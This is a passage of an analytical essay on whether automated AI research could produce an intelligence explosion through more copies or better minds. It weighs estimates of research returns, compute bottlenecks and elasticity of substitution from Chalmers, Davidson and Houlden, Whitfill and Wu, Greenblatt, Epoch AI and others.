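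The second premise depends on how people first make AI. Chalmers thinks it holds if the method is "extendible", meaning that improving the method yields more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Human reproduction does not, because improving how people conceive would not make their children more intelligent. Brain emulation alone does not qualify either, because once an emulation behaves like the original brain, making it more accurate won't make it more intelligent. A company with a million emulations might therefore have no obvious way to reach AI+. But Chalmers allows that emulations running on fast hardware or in large clusters could find another way much sooner than people would.

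The third premise relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation were 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designers. But if the first improvement were 10 percent, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on, no generation would ever be more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the original designers.

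These percentages also depend on how we measure intelligence. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. He thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind. But he adds that a limited gain in intelligence would still produce some of the effects of an explosion if combined with a large gain in speed, so his reply relies partly on quantitative superiority.

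### Cheaper copies

The argument from quantity needs different premises:

1. AI can do all the work of AI research about as well as skilled human researchers.
2. Some of this research makes the AI cheaper to run, so the same chips can run more copies.
3. The extra copies speed up the research by more than enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

If all three are true, the number of copies grows faster and faster, although none is ever more able than the first.

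Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model that ignores improvements in ability. It starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, it has found a way to run on half the computing power, so the same chips can run two copies. This first doubling takes two months.

Later doublings need more papers, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Suppose the number of papers needed triples each time. The second doubling needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third needs 18, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress fizzles out.

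Now suppose that the number of papers grows by only half each time. The second doubling needs three papers and takes 1.5 months, and the third needs 4.5 papers and takes about 1.1 months. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the times add up to

2 / (1 − 3/4) = 8 months,

however many doublings there are. Taken literally, the model gives an infinite number of researchers after eight months. In reality, there must be some limit to how cheaply a given set of chips can run a mind, so the growth would slow at some point.

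The dividing line is where the number of papers exactly doubles each time. Economists express this as the *returns to software research*, *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the toy model, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

| Papers needed for successive doublings | *r* | Length of the first three doublings | Time to reach a million copies |
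|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 0.63 | 2, 3 and 4.5 months | About 1,100 years |
| 2, 4, 8 | 1 | 2, 2 and 2 months | 40 months |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 1.7 | 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months | Just under 8 months |

If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips, which Eth and Davidson call a *software intelligence explosion*. If *r* is below 1, progress slows, though perhaps only gradually. In one of their examples, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. With *r* at 3, the second, third and fourth doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

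The toy model also leaves out the parallel penalty by assuming that two researchers write exactly twice as many papers as one. If the penalty λ is 0.6, each doubling in the case where the number of papers grows by half would take 99 percent as long as the one before, and the total time would rise from eight months to about 16 years. Estimates of *r* from real research already include this penalty, because human researchers also get in one another's way.

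### Estimating the returns

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the work by comparing the growth of research effort with the progress it produced. Epoch AI did this for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of researchers. Each time effort doubled, the computing power needed to train a system to a given level halved about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

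Those figures concern efficiency, and most are above 1, which favors the argument from quantity. But they come from years when researchers had a growing supply of computing power for experiments. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden start from the figure of 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it for a world in which AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips.

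| Adjustment | Reason | Value of *r* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Image recognition | 1.4 |
| × 2 | Better training also makes models more able | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Developers also improve models after training | 4 |
| × 3/4 | Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | Researchers no longer get larger and larger computers to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| × 0.7 | Software has less room left to improve | 1.2 |

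The factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months when it held performance fixed. Some of the faster progress may have come from easy improvements at scales of computing that nobody had used before, and such improvements would run out if the chips stayed the same.

The last adjustment assumes that software can improve by about 10 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits, and that *r* falls steadily to zero as it does. Software would have improved by three of those orders of magnitude by 2030, leaving *r* at 70 percent of its original value.

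The final figure of 1.2 is the median of Davidson and Houlden's range, which runs from 0.4 to 3.6 and gives about a 60 percent chance that progress at first accelerates. At 1.2, the acceleration is gentle, since each doubling in their full model takes about 97 percent as long as the one before. It also ends early, because *r* falls below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the remaining distance to its limits.

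Even so, they put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60 percent, and more than ten years at about 20 percent. Much of this probability comes from the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, which can happen even if progress doesn't accelerate afterwards.

### Taking out the gains in ability

An appendix to the same paper estimates *r* with the gains in ability left out. Davidson and Houlden again start from 1.4. They lower it because better training methods usually reduce the compute needed to run a model by less than they reduce the compute needed to train one. They then raise it to account for other ways to run models with less compute, such as storing the parameters less precisely or passing easy tasks to smaller models. They end up with a range of 1 to 2 and conclude that *r* still seems fairly likely to be above 1.

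However, the appendix does not apply the last three reductions in the table. Those reductions seem to belong there too, since the chips would be just as fixed and the easy improvements just as scarce if the copies were only getting cheaper. Davidson and Houlden do not make this calculation, but it is short:

1 × 3/4 × 9/16 × 0.7 ≈ 0.3, and 2 × 3/4 × 9/16 × 0.7 ≈ 0.6.

With *r* between 0.3 and 0.6, an intelligence explosion driven only by adding copies would fizzle out. If we take the middle of this range and keep the main estimate's uncertainty of a factor of three either way, the chance that *r* is above 1 drops from about 60 percent to about 10 percent.

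This figure is a product of rough guesses and could easily be too low. The reductions are based on evidence about training, but some ways to cut running costs, such as reusing earlier results, need few large experiments. A preliminary analysis by Epoch AI also suggests that *r* may be higher for language models than for image recognition. Quantity alone could therefore still drive the loop, as the toy model shows in principle. But on the central estimates it doesn't, and the case for acceleration relies on better minds.

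The final estimate of *r* is quite sensitive to how many doublings of copies a doubling of training efficiency is worth. If it were worth 1.7 instead of 2, *r* would be almost exactly 1, and at 2.5 it would be 1.5. Whether progress accelerates in the central case therefore depends on how much a better researcher is worth compared with more researchers, which nobody has measured well.

But AI can improve without surpassing the best people. Suppose the first AI researchers are as good as an average professional in the field and the next generation is as good as the best. Research would speed up a great deal, although no copy could yet do anything that a person could not. The factor of 2 includes gains like this. A software explosion may therefore need AI minds to improve from the start, but not need them to be qualitatively superior to people until much later.

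Even in a fizzle, the number of copies could grow a lot. Suppose running costs now halve every six months, and AI researchers at first make this eight times faster, in line with Davidson and Houlden's median. With *r* between 0.3 and 0.6 and the rest of their model unchanged, the number of copies would grow 30-fold to 400-fold in the first year. A company that started with 100,000 human-level researchers would end the year with at least three million.

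### What the explosion produces

An explosion driven by one kind of superiority may or may not produce the other. In the toy model's fastest case, the number of copies grows explosively, and a million researchers soon write a million papers a month. None of them has a better mind than the first researcher, who could have written any one of those papers.

Chalmers gives a version of his argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It needs one capacity that amplifies itself, which he calls G, and another that we care about, H. He suggests programming ability as an example of G and some kind of reasoning for H. An explosion in G brings an explosion in H only if large enough increases in G always produce some increase in H.

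We can also let G be the amount of research that a fixed stock of chips can do. If H is the ability to check millions of programs for errors, it will grow with the number of copies, but if H is the ability to have an idea that no human-level mind could have, extra copies may not increase it at all. Chalmers points out that an indirect link between G and H is enough, in which G increases the ability to create systems that have H. For example, a million copies might train a model that has the idea even if they never have it themselves.

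There is good reason to expect human-level copies to succeed in making models more able, because human researchers have been doing this for years and the copies would do the same job in much larger numbers. Genewein and colleagues think that AI no better than people at AI research could still accelerate it through numbers and speed, until it met some other obstacle. Evaluation could be one such obstacle, because the copies can't keep improving a model unless they can tell which changes are improvements.

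The same discoveries often make AI systems both more capable and cheaper to run. An intelligence explosion would remain purely quantitative only if developers always chose cheaper copies over more capable systems, or if ability stopped improving while running costs kept falling.

Brain emulations are probably the best candidate for a purely quantitative explosion, because they are easy to copy but may be hard to improve. Yudkowsky discusses a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run emulations that can do any skilled human work, and the world economy doubles within months. The model includes no minds smarter than humans, so Yudkowsky treats it as an economic speed-up and reserves "intelligence explosion" for smarter minds making still smarter ones. By his definition, quantity alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion, whatever the value of *r*.

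Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would not amount to superintelligence. As a rough standard, they suggest a system that can reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, in perhaps a tenth of the time. An equal number of expert-level copies, each thinking ten times as fast, would do the same amount of thinking in one year. With somewhat more copies or better coordination, they could meet the standard even if no copy were more able than an expert.

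Yudkowsky also describes a scenario in which engineers build AIs as able as John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries are gone, and millions of these AIs accomplish only logarithmically more than one. If each tenfold increase in their number adds the same amount of progress, going from one to a million adds six such amounts, and going from a million to a billion adds only three more. Copies would then cost more than they were worth. Attempts to produce better minds also fail in this scenario.

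An intelligence explosion driven by better minds would almost certainly also produce huge numbers of copies. By Greenblatt's estimates, a million-fold gain in effective compute would yield roughly 1,000 times as many copies and make each one far more capable. It would be hard to tell from the outcome alone which kind of superiority had driven the explosion.

The feedback can also pass through the data an AI learns from. Genewein and colleagues compare improvements in an AI's design to genetic evolution, and improvements in its learning material to cultural evolution. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games it played against itself, while its design stayed the same. This works easily in games, where the rules determine who won.

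Their third comparison is with cooperation. When agents specialise, they can do the same work with fewer resources and use the savings to support more agents, which allows further specialisation. This loop could run on quantity alone. But Genewein and colleagues note that AI teams currently gain mostly from working in parallel, that their specialisation is often superficial, and that nobody knows how much this kind of improvement will matter.

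### Adding more chips

The argument from quantity is harder to make if the stock of chips is fixed, because running more copies then requires inventing a more efficient way to run them. With twice as many chips, a company could run twice as many copies of the model it already has. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if AI also took over chip design and manufacture.

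| Work that AI takes over | Delay before the results help AI | Chance that this loop accelerates by itself | Room for improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Research on chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make a stock of chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Building and running chip factories | Years | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth |

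These probabilities are very rough estimates and ignore human obstacles such as regulation and war. The chance of acceleration rises to about 75 percent with the first two loops together, and to about 90 percent with all three. The figure for software is a little lower than Davidson and Houlden's 60 percent, although Forethought cites their estimate of *r*.

Chip research has had much better returns than software research. Each time total effort doubled, computing power per dollar doubled about five times. That effort included physical resources as well as thinking, so AI that contributed only thinking would get fewer doublings. But the number could still be well above one, and none of the gain depends on better minds. The argument from quantity is therefore stronger for hardware than for software, provided that someone keeps manufacturing and installing the new chips.

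Manufacturing needs even less invention. If robots can do all the work of mining, construction and assembly, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip factories. This gives steady exponential growth without new ideas, as long as raw materials don't become much harder to extract. Even a small improvement in the robots makes the growth accelerate. At one doubling a year, the number of chips would grow by five orders of magnitude in about 17 years, and they could all run the same AI model as at the start.

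The delays in the table affect the speed of an explosion as much as the returns do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. The number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes, because the reaction could not sustain itself without the small share of neutrons that appeared after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which appear almost immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

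A software loop with modest returns could progress faster than a factory loop with excellent ones for years. Forethought thinks AI will probably also automate software research first, since it involves no physical work and the labs can collect all the data they need from their own staff. The software loop, which depends most on improving minds, is therefore likely to start first, and the factory loop, which can run on quantity alone, is likely to start last.

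### Can a designer outdo itself?

A mathematical result appears to rule out the better-mind version of the intelligence explosion for any designer working alone. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, imagines a machine that sits in an empty room forever and lists everything it knows. He ranks such machines by the infinite numbers they can identify.

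These numbers, called ordinals, continue counting past the finite ones. After 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω + ω and beyond. Describing a larger ordinal often means noticing a pattern in the earlier descriptions and using it to describe an ordinal larger than all of theirs. Alexander thinks this requires the kind of creativity and generalisation we associate with intelligence. A machine's rank is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which it knows a valid description.

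Suppose machine A designs machine B, knows its complete code, and knows that B never believes anything false. A can use the code to define the collection of all descriptions that B will ever accept as describing ordinals. Since B believes nothing false, they all do describe ordinals, so A can describe an ordinal larger than all of them. B cannot identify that ordinal. A therefore ranks above B, and no machine can design a superior under these conditions.

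The result might not hold for two designers who each write part of a third machine's code and hide that part from the other. Neither would know the whole code, so the proof would not apply, and the third machine could outrank both. This would be an unusual advantage of having more than one mind, because it comes from secrecy rather than more thinking, and copies that shared all their work would lose it.

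In practice, a lone designer probably doesn't need the escape. A developer has a neural network's code and parameters but can't know that all its beliefs are true, and some beliefs of current models are clearly false. The ranking also counts everything a machine could work out given unlimited time, so the designer outranks its creation in the same sense that a person with a pencil and endless paper can do anything a computer can. DeepMind's engineers knew all of AlphaGo Zero's code, but that knowledge didn't help them beat it at Go.

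The proof shows, whether or not one accepts the ranking, that there can be no infinite chain of machines in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next. But an explosion does not need an infinite chain. On Chalmers's assumptions, 49 generations of 10 percent improvements would be more than enough. Alexander concludes only that an explosion is not inevitable.

### An explosion of societies

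Other critics accept that an explosion may happen but expect it to take a different form. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that the picture of one giant mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. They expect intelligence to grow "like a city", with billions of people working alongside hundreds of billions and eventually trillions of AI agents. An agent with a difficult task could create new versions of itself, give each a part of the task and combine the results. Any of these versions could do the same with its own part, and the group could disband when the work was finished.

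Their main evidence is historical. They argue that language, writing, law and bureaucracy each increased intelligence by connecting people in new ways, without improving individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. This supports the idea that quantity and organisation can achieve a great deal once individual minds are good enough.

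The history of cities is weaker evidence that better minds were unimportant. The essay also cites the growth of primate intelligence with the size of social groups, but the hypothesis behind this example links larger groups to larger brains, which improve the individual. Human institutions have never had the option of replacing their members with more able ones, as an AI developer does each time it trains a new model, so the history of cities can't show whether a developer would do better to add agents or to improve them.

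The essay also draws on evidence from single models. In earlier experiments, Evans and colleagues found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate, in which different points of view question and correct one another, though nobody had trained them to do so. Rewarding models only for right answers made this behaviour more common, and strengthening it made them more accurate on hard problems. Evans and colleagues take this as a sign that good reasoning is social even within one mind.

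If so, the result also suggests that a single copy can get some of the benefits of a group. This fits Tran and Kiela's finding that one agent usually did slightly better than a team given the same amount of thinking. A developer would then have more reason to give each copy longer to think instead of organising copies into debates.

The essay doesn't estimate how fast a society of agents would improve, or whether each improvement would make the next one easier. So it could be right about the form of an explosion even if better models drove it. Genewein and colleagues list as an open question whether copies with different instructions and experience can add to one another's abilities as human specialists do. How much a society could achieve with the same model throughout depends partly on the answer.

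## When experiments are limited by computing power

A researcher with an idea for improving an AI model usually has to test it by training one model with the change and one without it, then comparing the two. Both training runs use chips. If a company replaces its researchers with a much larger number of AI copies, it gets many more ideas and gets the code for testing them much sooner, but it still has the same number of chips and needs some of them to run the copies.

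Suppose a company has enough computing power to run 100 large experiments a year, and five of them lead to an improvement. With ten times as many researchers, it would have ten times as many proposals to choose from. But it could still run only 100 experiments, and if the researchers were no better at choosing, about five would succeed. Progress would have hit a *compute bottleneck*, a limit set by the computing power available for experiments, however much thinking the researchers do.

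The more that thinking can replace experiments, the less this limit matters. Researchers with more time can catch a bug before a training run starts, stop a failing run early, or find a smaller test that answers the same question.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, a company that wants the same results at the lowest cost uses about σ percent more computing per worker. If σ is zero, neither input can replace the other, just as extra drivers without taxis carry no passengers. If σ is well above 1, the company can manage with very little of one input if it has plenty of the other.

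Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, built a model of AI research around this number. In their model, a company's algorithms improve at the rate

θ × *A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is the computing power for experiments and *L* is research labour. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next improvement, λ is the parallel penalty, and θ is a constant. *F* combines the two inputs into research effort:

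*F*(*K*, *L*) = (γ × *K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × *L*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where γ is the weight of computing power. (When σ is exactly 1, this becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ).) Labour is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, which closes the loop.

The table shows how much research effort grows when labour grows and the computing power for experiments stays fixed, assuming both inputs have equal weight and start at the same level.

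| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 900 times | 2.0 | 4.5 | 30 | 240 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

When σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, and a million times as many researchers can't break through it. Whitfill and Wu derive a different condition for an explosion in each case:

- If σ is below 1, φ must be above 1.
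- If σ is 1, φ + (1 − γ)λ must be above 1.
- If σ is above 1, φ + λ must be above 1.

With σ below 1, adding labour soon stops helping, so progress can accelerate only if each improvement makes the next one proportionally easier. A constant staff of humans would then be enough to set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. With σ above 1, their condition for an explosion is that *r* is above 1. Davidson and Houlden's formula for the effect of more and faster researchers corresponds to σ = 1, where limited compute slows progress but never stops it.

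### Two estimates from four companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by shifting their spending towards computing, then computing and researchers are substitutes.

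The companies did shift, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. On this evidence, enough thinking could make up for a shortage of chips, so a software explosion would be possible.

But if researchers have to test their ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, a fixed amount of computing allows fewer useful experiments as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments at the scale of a frontier training run. The price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value in the example of the taxis and drivers.

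The two versions have opposite implications, and the data don't settle which is right. Allowing for the size of frontier training runs changed the estimate drastically, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the correct input. That counts against the figure of 2.58. The figure near zero has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on computing power for research and assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As a result, every company in their data could run the same number of frontier experiments every year. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed much.

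Even the optimistic estimate depends on the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when the data are restricted to 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when the price of computing is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but a value below 1 implies a stall rather than an explosion, though 0.89 is too close to 1 to show which side the true value is on. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds the evidence as a whole inconclusive. The limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing as frontier training runs grow, but it is unclear whether they do.

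The model also treats all labour as equal in quality. A copy counts for as much as any human researcher, and progress changes only the number of copies. Even an estimated σ of zero would therefore show only that more researchers of the same kind can't get past the bottleneck, not what better researchers could do with the same chips.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, tried to get around the lack of data with a thought experiment. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of computing power but have very different amounts of labour.

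| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a frontier AI company | What such a company could hire if it expanded rapidly | The level of the world's 100 best |
| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

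NormalCorp resembles a frontier company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research. The AI copies think 50 times faster than people, so they do 50 years of work in one year. SlowCorp differs from NormalCorp in the opposite direction.

Greenblatt guesses that SlowCorp would make at most a tenth of NormalCorp's progress. If so, he argues, AutomatedCorp should make at least ten times as much progress as NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why extra labour stops being useful at about the level of today's companies.

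The figure of 20 doesn't require any mind better than the best people. With 50 times as many researchers, 50 times the speed and λ at 0.6, Davidson and Houlden's formula gives about 23 before accounting for quality. So the guess is roughly what one would expect if thinking can partly replace experiments, but it isn't independent evidence that thinking can do so.

Someone who believes in a strong bottleneck can accept the first guess and reject the second. SlowCorp does 250 times less thinking than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp does 2,500 times more. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, SlowCorp's research effort would be about 125 times lower than NormalCorp's, while AutomatedCorp's would be only twice as high. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat. A farmer with 100 times less water would harvest very little, but 100 times more water would hardly improve the harvest.

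This explanation works only if today's companies happen to have about the right balance of labour and chips. That may be no coincidence, because a company can move money between salaries and computing until both are equally worth buying. Greenblatt doubts that this makes a big difference. Research computing has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012, so there can't be just one narrow range in which both inputs are useful. Companies also can't hire much faster or better employees at any price. He imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people, and whose best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. They could wrongly argue that a company like NormalCorp would waste so much extra labour on a fixed supply of chips.

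The comparison has other asymmetries, and Greenblatt and Lifland try to correct some of them. Workers get in one another's way more as their numbers grow, so Greenblatt and Lifland made SlowCorp's staff only a fifth the size of NormalCorp's, but AutomatedCorp's 50 times as large. People may get much less than a fiftieth of a year's work done in a week, because they need time to get started. Quality also changes differently at each step, since SlowCorp has lost its best people, whereas AutomatedCorp has made everybody as good as the best. If a few top people make most of the important decisions, losing them would hurt much more than having thousands of them would help.

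One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* also pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and no time for an ordinary training run, which can take months. Companies have adapted their methods to the present ratio of people to chips. A company that had always had SlowCorp's resources would have automated far more of its testing, so it would do better than a normal company that suddenly lost its staff. The commenter had no idea how much better, and so got no useful intuition from the comparison.

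Another objection, which underlies Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, is that computing power has grown enormously but the number of experiments a company can run near the frontier has not. The growth since 2012 therefore doesn't show that researchers could manage with far fewer near-frontier experiments. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could lower the frontier by aiming for a final training run of about 10^25 operations and running many experiments close to that size. He estimated that this might mean giving up three orders of magnitude of training compute, worth a little over four years of progress in algorithms. A company whose research had become 20 times faster could make that up in a few months.

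The commenter accepted that this was a plausible strategy but doubted that small experiments would always be informative. It's hard to see how anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), because such models may be too weak to show any benefit. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises the same difficulty about two of the field's most important advances, which pay off only at large scale: the transformer, the design behind current language models, and the mixture of experts, in which only part of a network works on each token. A million copies restricted to small experiments might have tried both and rejected them.

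### Better experiments from the same chips

*Research taste* is skill at choosing which experiments and ideas to pursue. In the example of the company that runs 100 experiments a year, better taste could raise the number of successes from 5 to 20. The company would then make four times as much progress with no extra chips. Better taste can speed up progress even when limited computing power stops additional researchers of the same ability from doing so, because it raises the average value of each experiment.

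Whitfill and Wu's second version has a place for part of this skill. They count the number of useful frontier experiments as

*x* × (computing power for research) / (computing power for a frontier training run),

where *x* reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If a test with a thousandth of the computing power is just as informative, *x* is 1,000. They keep *x* fixed, on the assumption that AI is no better at extrapolating than people are. Suppose instead that AI gets better at it. If σ is zero and experiments are the scarce input, doubling the number of copies achieves nothing, but doubling *x* doubles research effort.

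A single improvement in taste would raise the ceiling once. For progress to keep accelerating, taste would have to keep improving along with the algorithms. If *x* grew in proportion to *A*^ε, with ε between 0 and 1, the condition for an explosion when σ is below 1 would change from φ > 1 to φ + ελ > 1. (This extension is not in Whitfill and Wu's paper.) Even a small ε would make the condition easier to meet, but their data don't show how large ε is.

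The gains from better taste in choosing experiments are also limited. If 5 of the company's 100 experiments succeed now, perfect choices could make at most 20 times as many succeed. To improve on that, a better researcher would have to think of experiments with more valuable results or find ways to make experiments smaller. Developing taste may also require computing power, since researchers seem to acquire most of it by running experiments and seeing what happens. Copies with little computing power for experiments might therefore develop it slowly.

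It's also unclear how much of this copies could achieve just by thinking for longer. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who considered what would happen if each employee were replaced by 30 copies that were equally able but 30 times faster. They estimated how much faster AI would progress overall, and how much sooner a project's experiments would be finished if the copies designed them better or ran them at smaller scales whenever possible.

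| Researcher | Overall pace of progress | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 15% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | About 3.3 times | Less than the 1.5 to 2 times from removing all bugs | More than from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 10 to 15% faster | 15 to 20% faster |

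Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. They disagreed widely about how much better the choice of experiments could be. One thought that many people are already good at choosing them, and that random variation in results limits how good anyone can be. Another suggested that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so copies with more time might pick a larger share of the valuable ones.

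Five people are too few to settle the matter, and they answered in March 2024, before reasoning models existed. The scenario also assumed that computing power kept growing at its usual rate and that the copies ran on additional chips, so they took no computing power away from experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, the estimates would presumably have been lower.

The interviews also concern copies with the same ability as the staff they replace, so any gain in choosing experiments comes from extra thought. A system with better taste in experiments than any person could add to that gain. Human-level copies might not match that system however long they thought, because they tend to make the same errors of judgement.

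AI 2027 distinguishes two stages of automation by their taste. It forecasts that a superhuman coder, which can program but need not be good at deciding what to program, would make AI progress about five times as fast. It gives a much larger multiplier for a superhuman researcher, which also matches the best people at choosing what to work on. These are guesses, and the larger one requires only that every copy have the best human taste. Present models may not be close to that, judging by their poor results on TASTE, the test of research judgement.

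But better minds don't remove the need for more copies. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to models that add up all research labour. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the prolific researcher Aschenbrenner imagined copying. Tadepalli instead divides AI progress into *efficiency*, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI has already mastered, and *capability*, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

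In this model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to grow fast enough, and the slower of the two limits the overall rate. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips must handle more tasks, with less computing power for each. Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07 and on capability at 3.45, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. Both estimates are very uncertain, and an explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations, which suggests that the supply of AI labour may be a tighter limit than the range of tasks it can do.

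Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so his figure of 49 percent doesn't reflect that bottleneck. He also defines "capability" as being able to do tasks that people already do, with no extra credit for doing them better than any person. The model is a good argument against relying on numbers alone, but it doesn't measure the value of superhuman taste.

### What sceptics expect

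Dwarkesh Patel hosted a discussion of these questions in November 2026 between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), they agreed on more than he had expected. They disagreed mainly about whether AI systems could improve their own software by many orders of magnitude, on a roughly fixed stock of chips and data, before progress stalled. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 percent chance within three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50 percent.

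Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects weaknesses such as models' need for large amounts of training data to disappear fairly quickly after that. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He thinks the evidence is too weak to make an explosion likely, though he doesn't claim to have shown that one is impossible.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes the economic case for such doubts. If research needed only researchers, Epoch AI would consider a software explosion about as likely as not. But of the kinds of software it has studied, AI has had both the fastest progress and the fastest growth in computing power for experiments, each by a factor of about three to four a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but doesn't show how far thinking could replace them. Epoch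 AI also cites an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same value held for AI research, it expects a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

A factory is a poor guide to an AI laboratory, as Epoch AI partly concedes by calling all this evidence low in quality. Research in other fields may be a better guide. The economist Benjamin Jones cites estimates from hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and the estimate for the median field is equivalent to σ = 0.5. These estimates, however, come from differences among the people in research teams, not from replacing people or experiments with machines.

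Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much even unlimited intelligence could speed up research with a bottleneck that strong. If machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely good at their present tasks, progress becomes only 2.25 times faster. If AI can do just half of the machines' tasks, because the rest need equipment such as microscopes, the speedup falls to 1.44 times. Infinitely capable machines that also took over 90 percent of the work people do now could make progress up to 225 times faster.

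Greater intelligence therefore relieves a bottleneck only if it improves the tasks that are holding up the work. Taste can help with a shortage of experiments because it affects which experiments a company runs and how large they have to be. A system with equal brilliance in another skill, such as writing code, would soon be limited by the supply of chips. Jones expects the limits to be much looser in fields where nearly all the work is cognitive, such as pure mathematics and software design.

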